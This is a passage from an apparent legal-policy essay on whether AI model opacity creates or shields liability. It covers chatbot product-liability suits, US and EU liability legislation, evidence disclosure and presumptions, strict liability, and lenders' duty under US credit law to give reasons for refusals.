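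Opacity was not among the defects, and anyone could have found the missing age check by opening the app. Conway's distinction becomes hard to apply once a claimant complains about the model itself. A chatbot's harmful reply is text, which sounds like expression, but it also results from how the developer trained the chatbot, which sounds like design. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, which a father is suing over his son's suicide, argued in May 2026 that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability. If courts agree, developers could face liability for the controls around a model but not for how the model works, and product liability law would not bear on interpretability in chatbots.

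Several later rulings in chatbot cases settled other points. In the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered suits against OpenAI from around the state to proceed together. The title of the proceedings does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the state cases would not resolve all the claims in a suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, and so refused to pause or dismiss it. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge in Texas let a child's claims against Character Technologies go ahead after an arbitrator found that they fell outside the arbitration clause.

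More rulings will follow. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) counted about two dozen suits in July 2026 and reported that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more. OpenAI is also contesting foreseeability and causation, defences it could raise even if every court called ChatGPT a product. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

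### What Congress might do

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. They present it in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* as a way to hold AI companies accountable without stopping innovation. The bill classifies AI systems as products and lets injured people sue in federal court. For design claims, it copies the Third Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative, except where a design is "manifestly unreasonable". Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing and auditing, so a claimant could name an audit that the developer skipped as the missing alternative. A separate clause makes developers strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, but it is unclear from the drafting whether a claimant who relies on that clause must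 also prove an alternative design.

The bill would cover financial and reputational injury, so a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm could sue without physical harm, which US tort law seldom allows. But it would mostly spare deployers. A company that licenses an AI system would not be liable merely for using it, and the court would have to drop that company from the case if the developer was before the court and able to pay, unless the company had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A bank that built its own credit model would count as a developer, while one that bought the same model would usually not be liable. The federal claim would give the buyer little reason to pay more for an interpretable model. State law would still give it some reason, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability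 Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to suits filed after its enactment even if the harm came earlier, and that this could be unfair. Covering earlier harm would also do little for deterrence, since developers cannot go back and redesign a product that has already injured someone. PolicySoup's bill tracker entry, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

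The proposals of autumn 2026 deal mainly with catastrophes and hacking. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The breadth of that override matters because most claims for injuries from AI rest on state law. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators differed over how far to go.

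At the September hearing, Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He then introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would hold developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than a design defect, so calling agents products would not by itself help victims much. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the act as draft legislation. Any of these bills that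 Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general principles of tort law can handle AI, and that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench large firms and lock in early designs. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also praised the flexibility of the common law at the Senate hearing, but urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Dickinson's objection has less force against the AI LEAD Act than against most AI bills, because much of the Act restates existing product law. The objection would be much stronger against a statute that required developers to build a particular kind of model.

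### The European directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 settles the dispute over software by making it a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive replaces the product liability directive of 1985. It treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the safety rules that apply to it. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent harm, as with a sepsis alarm, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. The claimant need not put forward an alternative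 design. But under Article 7 a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market or arrives later, so a patient cannot win just by pointing to a rival's interpretable model.

The developer remains liable after the sale for as long as it controls the product. It is liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe. This suits AI better than assessing the product only as it was when sold, because developers often learn how a model fails from its use.

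The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover pure financial loss, and its recitals say that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Most people refused a loan or a job by an algorithm therefore cannot claim under the directive and must rely on other laws. It gives lenders and recruiters almost no incentive to use models that people can understand.

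Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. As of June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its legislation, while Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden had published drafts. If a state misses the deadline, victims there normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. They would depend on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

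A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Jones Day reports that the German and Swedish drafts keep this defence and the Finnish draft does not. A developer could not win with it merely by showing that nobody understood its model, because tests can reveal a defect without explaining it. Tests on enough women with unusual heart symptoms, for example, would have revealed the bad triage scores.

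The directive also makes defects easier to prove through new rules on disclosure and presumptions, which may matter more to developers of opaque models than the test for defectiveness does.

### Is opacity ever enough?

In Europe and the US, a claim over a defective product requires harm caused by the defect. If an opaque triage model scored every patient correctly, no patient could sue over doctors' inability to follow its working. In most cases, the claimant will therefore do better to show that the model performs unsafely, for example by missing heart attacks in women under 55, and leave the developer to explain why.

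However, a product can be defective because it hides a danger. A pressure cooker that gives no sign of the steam still inside it is unsafe even if it cooks perfectly. A triage model has a similar fault if it shows a confident score for a patient quite unlike anyone in its training data. The reasonable alternative is an on-screen alert, which costs little and need not make the scores less accurate. The claimant's lawyers can check whether the alert would have appeared in her case, but they would still need to show that the doctor would have acted on it. This claim is far easier to make than one that requires a different model, and a developer worried about it can add the alert and keep the opaque model.

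Safety legislation could go further by making opacity a defect, rather than leaving the question to judges applying the general test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Once those duties apply, a claimant could argue under Article 7 that a system in breach of them lacks the safety the law requires. The AI LEAD Act has a comparable rule, under which a system that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that statute or regulation was meant to reduce. Even then, the patient would have to prove that a doctor who could interpret the score would have kept her in hospital.

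## Does opacity protect a defendant in court?

Opacity often protects a defendant when the claimant bears the burden of proof, as in most tort cases. If neither side proves a fact, the side with the burden loses. A patient who cannot discover why a triage model gave her a low score may lose for that reason alone. Courts and legislatures can improve her position with a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. Opacity can then hurt the defendant, because a firm that cannot explain its own model may be unable to disprove the presumed fact.

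### What opacity is worth to a firm

Suppose claimants must prove fault to recover $1 million in damages for an injury. Suppose also that they win 10 percent of cases against firms with opaque systems and 40 percent against firms with explainable ones, because an explainable system gives their lawyers more evidence. The average claim then costs a firm $100,000 if its system is opaque and $400,000 if it is explainable, so opacity saves the firm $300,000 per claim.

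Now suppose courts presume fault when a system is too opaque for the claimant to examine, and her chance of winning against such a system rises to 80 percent. The average claim over an opaque system now costs $800,000, so opacity costs the firm $400,000 per claim. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of actual win rates.

An explainable system may also injure fewer people, but when claimants must prove fault, it would have to prevent many injuries to pay for itself. A firm facing ten claims over an opaque system expects to pay $1 million. It would expect to pay the same for two and a half claims over an explainable system, so the explainable system would have to prevent three quarters of the injuries for the firm to break even. The interpretable triage model in the earlier example prevented only a sixth, even with good review.

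### What a claimant has to explain

Dickinson describes how AI's complexity can hide the details of any carelessness, so that a claimant fails to meet the burden of proof even when it seems someone must have made a mistake. Courts in the mid-twentieth century faced a similar problem with manufactured goods and responded with strict product liability.

Experts could have great difficulty proving causation even if the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) reaches this conclusion through examples involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. One reason for the difficulty is that these systems learn correlations rather than causes, so a vision system that works well in testing may fail to recognise an object in unfamiliar light. Another is that some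 systems keep learning, and may have changed since the accident.

A claimant does not need to explain everything about a model, as Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell point out in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022). Dela Cruz summarises their view in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022* (2022): an explanation should fit the elements of the claim, meaning the specific facts that the claimant must prove. The paper matches methods of explanation to the elements of claims for misleading conduct, negligence and defective products.

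Negligence depends largely on how the firm behaved. *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock, 2022), an article for general readers, recalls *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. A manufacturer can be liable for an unsafe bottling process even if it could not predict how snails would behave. Similarly, a court can judge a developer by its testing, audits and monitoring.

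By this reasoning, the heart patient needs a different explanation for each part of her case. To prove careless testing, she needs records of the patients the developer tested the model on. To prove a defect, she needs the model's error rate for women with unusual symptoms. Causation is the only part for which she might need to know why the model scored her as it did, for example whether the outdated diagnosis in her file lowered the score. Her lawyers could find that out by deleting the diagnosis and running the model again, even if nobody understood how it worked.

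An Australian case against Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, involved tests of this kind. The competition regulator sued the company for advertising that it would find customers the "best price". SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020) reports that the experts for both sides agreed that the top offer was more expensive than an alternative in 66.8 percent of listings. Even Trivago's own expert ranked the fee that a booking site offered Trivago per click as the second most important influence on which offer came top. The Federal Court found the advertising misleading in 2020 and imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million in 2022. Snoswell and colleagues say that the regulator's expert lacked full access to the system, whereas SCL says that both experts could see the algorithm in confidence. Either way, the judge relied mainly on the results of test queries.

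The case is more encouraging for regulators than for injured patients, because a regulator can use averages over many searches to prove that an advertisement was misleading, while a patient has to show what happened to her. The testing was also laborious, with experts producing hundreds of pages of analysis and four versions of the answers. Snoswell and colleagues warn that such work will probably be expensive.

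### Getting hold of the evidence

The patient's lawyers need access to the triage model to run it again, and they may have to ask the court to order disclosure (discovery in the US), which means that the other side must hand over evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a Catch-22 in which courts want claimants to show why they need access, but claimants cannot show this without access. The cases they discuss are about crime, immigration, housing, insurance and copyright rather than negligence, but an injured patient could easily meet the same obstacle.

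Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought that published articles and patents already described the method well enough.

But a description of a method can leave out choices that matter. When experts audited the code of FST, a similar program, they found that it discarded some of the less informative genetic evidence, which led it to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. This step was not in the documentation. The experts could examine the code only because a court had ordered its release in an earlier case. The defendant in *State v. Pickett* (2021) used the FST audit to help persuade a New Jersey court to grant access to TrueAllele's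 code. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support.

Organisations also resist disclosure by arguing that the software hardly matters because a person made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the immigration authorities said that Chinook, a program that condenses each applicant's file for an officer, only displays information. The court refused access to the officers' working notes. State Farm, an insurer that two Black homeowners are suing for discrimination, admits using almost two dozen automated tools but says that its employees decide each claim individually. If the court accepts this, the homeowners may have to sue alone instead of on behalf of a class of customers, which would leave less money at stake to justify hiring experts.

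Nominal review can therefore benefit a firm even if the reviewers never catch an error, but it can also backfire. The insurer UnitedHealth says its nH Predict model only guided decisions about patients' care after hospital. UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that physicians would make those decisions, and a court has let patients' families pursue the claim that it broke this promise.

Even claimants who get access may struggle to use it. In the copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, the company provided two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the Times had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence, the programs and results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. Few injured patients could pay for such a search, even if none of it had to be redone.

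Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and claimants usually lack: the model, its data, its documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and software tools. They argue that some of these can often substitute for others. A developer that wants to keep its source code secret, for example, could let the claimant's expert run supervised tests.

They propose a three-step test for judges. The court first asks whether the claimant cannot prove her case now but could if she had the developer's access. If so, it compares the access she wants with the minimum she would need to reproduce the basis of her claim. It favours her request if

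benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

where the risk is the developer's, such as the chance of losing a trade secret. The developer can then propose a substitute, provided that it would be just as useful as evidence. For the heart patient, the minimum might be permission to run the model on her record with and without the old diagnosis.

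Judges would struggle to put numbers into this formula because such access has no market price. The formula's main advantage is that it gives claimants a definite minimum to ask for, which a developer could not refuse simply by calling the model confidential.

### Rules that help the claimant

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from a kind of accident that ordinarily results from carelessness. For example, a patient who wakes from surgery with a sponge inside her does not have to show who miscounted the sponges. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should develop a similar rule for foundation models. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong.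 In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

Courts could decide what counts as a malfunction by asking whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Ramakrishnan thinks the rule would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the leading labs or depend on them for access.

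The rule would suit chatbots better than triage models. A triage model's low score for one woman with jaw pain is weak evidence of carelessness, because even the best available model will miss some heart attacks.

A court can also hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it, which lawyers call an adverse inference. AI developers update and retire their models, so the version that scored a patient may be gone by the time she sues. The risk of an adverse inference gives firms a reason to keep old versions and logs. The inference is less useful against a firm that never made a record and had no duty to make one. Keeping records also does not make an opaque model easier to understand.

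The EU's new product liability directive goes further. Under Article 9, once a claimant has made a plausible claim for compensation, the court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and the developer can ask for evidence it needs from the claimant. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), such access was previously available only in the US, the UK and other common-law countries.

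Article 10 makes it easier to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Courts can apply presumptions in four main situations:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

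The rule on complexity can apply to both the defect and the causal link. The claimant must still show that the defect or link she wants the court to presume is likely, so opacity alone does not win her the case.

This rule comes closest to the scenario in which opacity costs the firm $400,000 per claim. A developer is less likely to face the presumption if an expert can readily examine its model. But a presumption decides a case only when the evidence leaves the question open. In the earlier example, doctors caught only 40 percent of the interpretable model's errors. A developer that could prove this figure might rebut a presumption of causation, because the doctor would probably have missed the error anyway. Without the figure, it could lose. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to measure how well doctors review their models' scores, especially if they expect doctors to catch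 fewer than half of the errors.

Gibson Dunn advises companies to map their supply chains, improve their documentation and review their contracts. None of this requires a more explainable model.

California's Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 statute, bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This weakens the argument that an unpredictable model broke the chain of causation, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of her case. The rule may not change much. Lior notes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision, but Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

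### The directive that Europe withdrew

The product liability directive does not help a patient who sues her hospital for negligence, or someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's algorithm. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. O'Shaughnessy explains that it included disclosure duties because the firms knew much more than the people suing them. It would also have let courts presume a causal link in some cases.

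The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. National rules of proof therefore still govern negligence claims against hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. A hospital may continue to benefit from a model's opacity after the developer has lost that advantage.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over the decision to withdraw the directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying people would expect the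 manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

The phone charger example is a poor argument for reviving this directive, because people injured by a defective AI product can already use the new product liability rules. The better argument concerns firms that use AI on other people. Kokalari's reply also has a weakness, because important parts of the AI Act do not apply yet.

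### Safety rules that do not apply yet

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Pinsent Masons gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI embedded in products such as medical devices and machinery.

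The delay matters because Article 10 lets a court presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, and a developer cannot break a rule that does not yet apply. The Act's duties on transparency and human oversight would be especially useful to someone complaining of opacity, who could point to an output that no user could interpret instead of reconstructing how the model produced it. But for almost 20 months after the new product liability rules take effect, people injured by AI in medical devices or machinery cannot rely on these duties. They can still use other safety rules, such as those for medical devices. The delay makes less difference to product claims over lending and hiring, most of which the directive excludes.

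The delay could also make claimants wait longer to cite breaches of the AI Act as evidence of negligence. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, predicted that English courts would treat a failure to provide the documentation, risk management or monitoring that the Act requires as strong evidence of negligence. The prediction concerned traffic management systems and assumed that the Act would apply to the defendant or that the UK would adopt equivalent standards.

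### Would strict liability make explanations unnecessary?

Some scholars see strict liability as a way to avoid the problem of opacity, because it does not depend on fault. Ramakrishnan discusses the best-known version of this argument, by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who fear that negligence claims over automated vehicles will become costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks this fear is probably overblown. In ordinary car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions to release a car and the car's overall fatality rate. They can do the same for self-driving cars, just as they already judge human carelessness without knowing how the brain works.

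Causation is a harder problem. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, points out that a claimant in negligence must connect her injury to the particular thing the developer did wrong. If the developer skipped a safety test, she has to show that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or withhold it. Under strict liability, she would not need to make this connection.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. For instance, if a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This reasoning could help the heart patient if the developer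 had carelessly failed to test its model on women with unusual symptoms. Even under strict liability, she would have to show that a correct score would have kept her in hospital.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much the public learns about AI companies. To prove negligence, claimants have to investigate a developer's tests, precautions and internal debates, and what they find can damage its reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that this damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Strict liability gives claimants less reason to investigate, though they may still do so to win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan's main example is the suits against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model before Google's. But present law gives these claimants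 reason to look for fault, so their suits are weak evidence of what claimants would do under strict liability.

Any form of liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because claimants can use a developer's test results to show that it knew of a risk. How a developer releases a model also affects what claimants can prove. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it lets anyone download the model instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Releasing the model for download is riskier, but it can therefore protect the developer in court. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make this problem worse. Under negligence, developers have a reason to hold back because a jury might find the release itself careless, and strict liability would remove that reason. Ramakrishnan suggests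 extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any liability rule will be enough without regulation that requires them to investigate.

Grozdanovski (2024) argues that a fair trial requires an explanation even if claimants could win without one, because the parties cannot argue on equal terms unless they can examine the reasons for a harmful automated decision.

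A presumption that applies only to opaque systems would give firms a reason to avoid opacity that strict liability would not. If claimants won 80 percent of cases against opaque and explainable systems alike, opacity would not change what a firm expected to pay per claim. An explainable system would save money only by preventing injuries. In the example of ten claims over an opaque system, the firm would expect to pay $8 million, and preventing a sixth of the injuries would save it about $1.3 million. It would buy the explainable system only if the system cost less than that.

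## When does the law require reasons for an automated decision?

Claims in negligence and product liability require an injury. If a bank's model correctly predicts that an applicant would default, and the bank refuses the loan without explanation, the applicant has suffered no harm that tort law would compensate. But the bank may still have broken a duty to give reasons, which is a legal duty to tell people why it made a decision about them.

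A duty of care gives a firm a legal incentive to understand its model only to the extent that doing so prevents harm. But a duty to give reasons applies to every refusal, including correct ones, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refuses applicants has a legal problem as soon as it sends its first refusal letter.

### Why tort law rarely asks for reasons

Tort law imposes no general duty to give reasons, because it compensates harm and the lack of an explanation seldom causes harm by itself. A private firm can usually turn a customer away without saying why. A claimant may get an explanation through disclosure, but only after alleging some other wrong.

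The doctrine of informed consent comes close to requiring reasons. Doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives to it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. But the duty doesn't extend to the reasoning that led the doctor to recommend the treatment. The law is unsettled on whether a doctor must also mention that a model suggested it. A patient who sues usually must also show that she was injured and would have chosen differently if the doctor had warned her.

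Insurers in many US states owe their customers a duty to handle claims in good faith. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that an insurer cannot reasonably deny a claim without thoroughly investigating it. The insurer had stopped paying benefits to a roofer injured in a fall without consulting his doctors. An insurer that let a model deny claims that no person had read would be exposed to the same liability, and patients have brought suits of this kind. But the customer generally has to show that the insurer owed the money, so an insurer that skipped the investigation would normally escape liability if the denial was correct.

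### What US lenders must tell people they refuse

The main American duty to give reasons comes from an anti-discrimination statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed the Act in 1974 and added the duty in 1976. According to a Senate report quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain themselves, and applicants would learn where their credit was weak and could correct mistakes.

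Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice stating the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when it closes an account, worsens the account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender cannot merely cite internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

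The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if the applicant cannot see how the car's age relates to repaying a loan.

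The duty therefore requires a lender to identify accurately which factors mattered to its decision, but not to explain why they mattered.

### One refusal, two notices

Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the bank uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 148. She gets 105. The bank could send her this:

"We are unable to approve your application because you did not achieve a qualifying score."

That notice is unlawful. To write a lawful one, the bank has to find out where she lost points. Under the CFPB commentary, the bank can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

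| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 62 | −42 | 70 | −50 |
| Age of automobile | 10 | 18 | −8 | 15 | −5 |
| Length of employment | 22 | 27 | −5 | 30 | −8 |
| Income relative to debts | 53 | 43 | +10 | 50 | +3 |
| Total | 105 | 150 | −45 | 165 | −60 |

Using the applicants who just passed, the bank might write:

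"Our principal reasons were delinquent credit obligations and age of automobile."

She checks her credit file, which the vague notice would have given her no reason to do, and finds that the late payments belong to someone with a similar name. With the correct history, she would get 65 points for that factor instead of 20, bringing her total to 150, and the bank would approve the loan.

If the late payments were hers, the refusal was correct and the specific notice does not get her the loan, but the vague notice would still have been unlawful.

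The example also shows that "the reason" for a decision depends partly on convention. If the bank compares her with all applicants, length of employment replaces age of automobile as the second reason, even though the scorecard is completely readable and nothing about her has changed. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary.

An opaque model makes this harder for the bank, because there may be no separate points to compare. A short employment history might matter only for applicants with old cars and high debts. The bank would have to rely on a post-hoc method such as SHAP, whose explanation could be wrong.

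A notice can give a reason and still be too vague to meet the legal requirement. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the lender told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient, when the actual problem was his short credit history. A federal appeals court found the notice inadequate because he could easily have thought he had listed too few references.

### What a bad notice costs

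An applicant can sue for any actual loss that a defective notice caused. She can also seek punitive damages, which the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* caps at $10,000 for an individual. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender that loses also pays the applicant's legal fees, and the court can order it to change its practices.

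For any lender worth more than $50 million, the ceiling on punitive damages in a class action is $500,000. If the lender sent bad notices to 100,000 people, those damages would cost it at most $5 per person. Congress raised the ceiling from $100,000 in 1976, according to a briefing on the bill in the Ford Library (1976). It has not raised it since, and inflation has removed more than four fifths of its value. A large bank could easily spend more than $500,000 on rebuilding a credit model.

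Lenders also have two defences. An inadvertent error, such as a computer malfunction that prints the wrong reasons, is not a violation if the lender corrects it promptly. This defence does not cover errors of legal judgment, such as deciding that a neural network is exempt. The Act, in the official text on govinfo, also protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if the agency later rescinds it. This protection makes the two methods in the commentary attractive, and both are much easier to apply to a scorecard than to a neural network.

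Applicants who were rightly refused may also be unable to seek damages in federal court, because the Supreme Court limited who can do so in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that people who complain of missing information must show that its absence had some adverse effect, such as making an error harder to correct. The woman with someone else's late payments could show this, but an applicant with an accurate file and a vague notice might not be able to, even though the lender broke the law in the same way. That applicant could try a state court, which the federal limit does not bind.

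Some courts have also not fully settled whether an applicant can sue over a notice without alleging discrimination. In *Barat v. Navy Federal* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit noted that it had never explicitly decided the question. It did not need to, because the lender did not dispute that an applicant could bring such a suit, and the court found that the applicant had not adequately alleged a defective notice. The government's sample form lists "poor credit performance with us" as an acceptable reason.

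### The circular on complex algorithms

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (May 2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders still owe specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. It wrote that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is not a defence, and that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give accurate reasons.

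In a footnote, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". That is about as close as a US regulator has come to telling lenders to use interpretable models, but it still left room for opaque ones. For instance, if SHAP attributes a rejection to late payments, a bank can remove them from the application and run the model again to see whether the result changes. Thousands of such tests might prove the method reliable, though one would not.

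The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one warning lenders not to rely on the sample forms when the listed reasons do not fit. Both appear in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal covered 67 documents, and the agency's reasons were not specific to credit models. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), Acting Director Russell Vought wrote that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. He added that the CFPB was cutting back enforcement and that nobody had good grounds to rely on non-binding documents. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

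The duty to give specific reasons survives because it comes from the statute rather than the circular. Neither the statute nor Regulation B makes an exception for complicated models, and an appendix to Regulation B contains the rule against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, takes the same view. Its deputy director, Diane Thompson, said "the law is still the law" and warned that firms ignoring it risk private lawsuits.

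Lenders no longer have a clear official statement about post-hoc explanations, and the CFPB is much less likely to act on that position. Private suits and state regulators now matter more, but private suits have the weaknesses just described.

### What changed in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, without adequate justification. For about fifty years, Regulation B treated disparate impact as a possible violation of the Act, but the amended rule requires intent.

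Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate impact claims. The Regulation B amendments did not change the rules on adverse action notices, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms.

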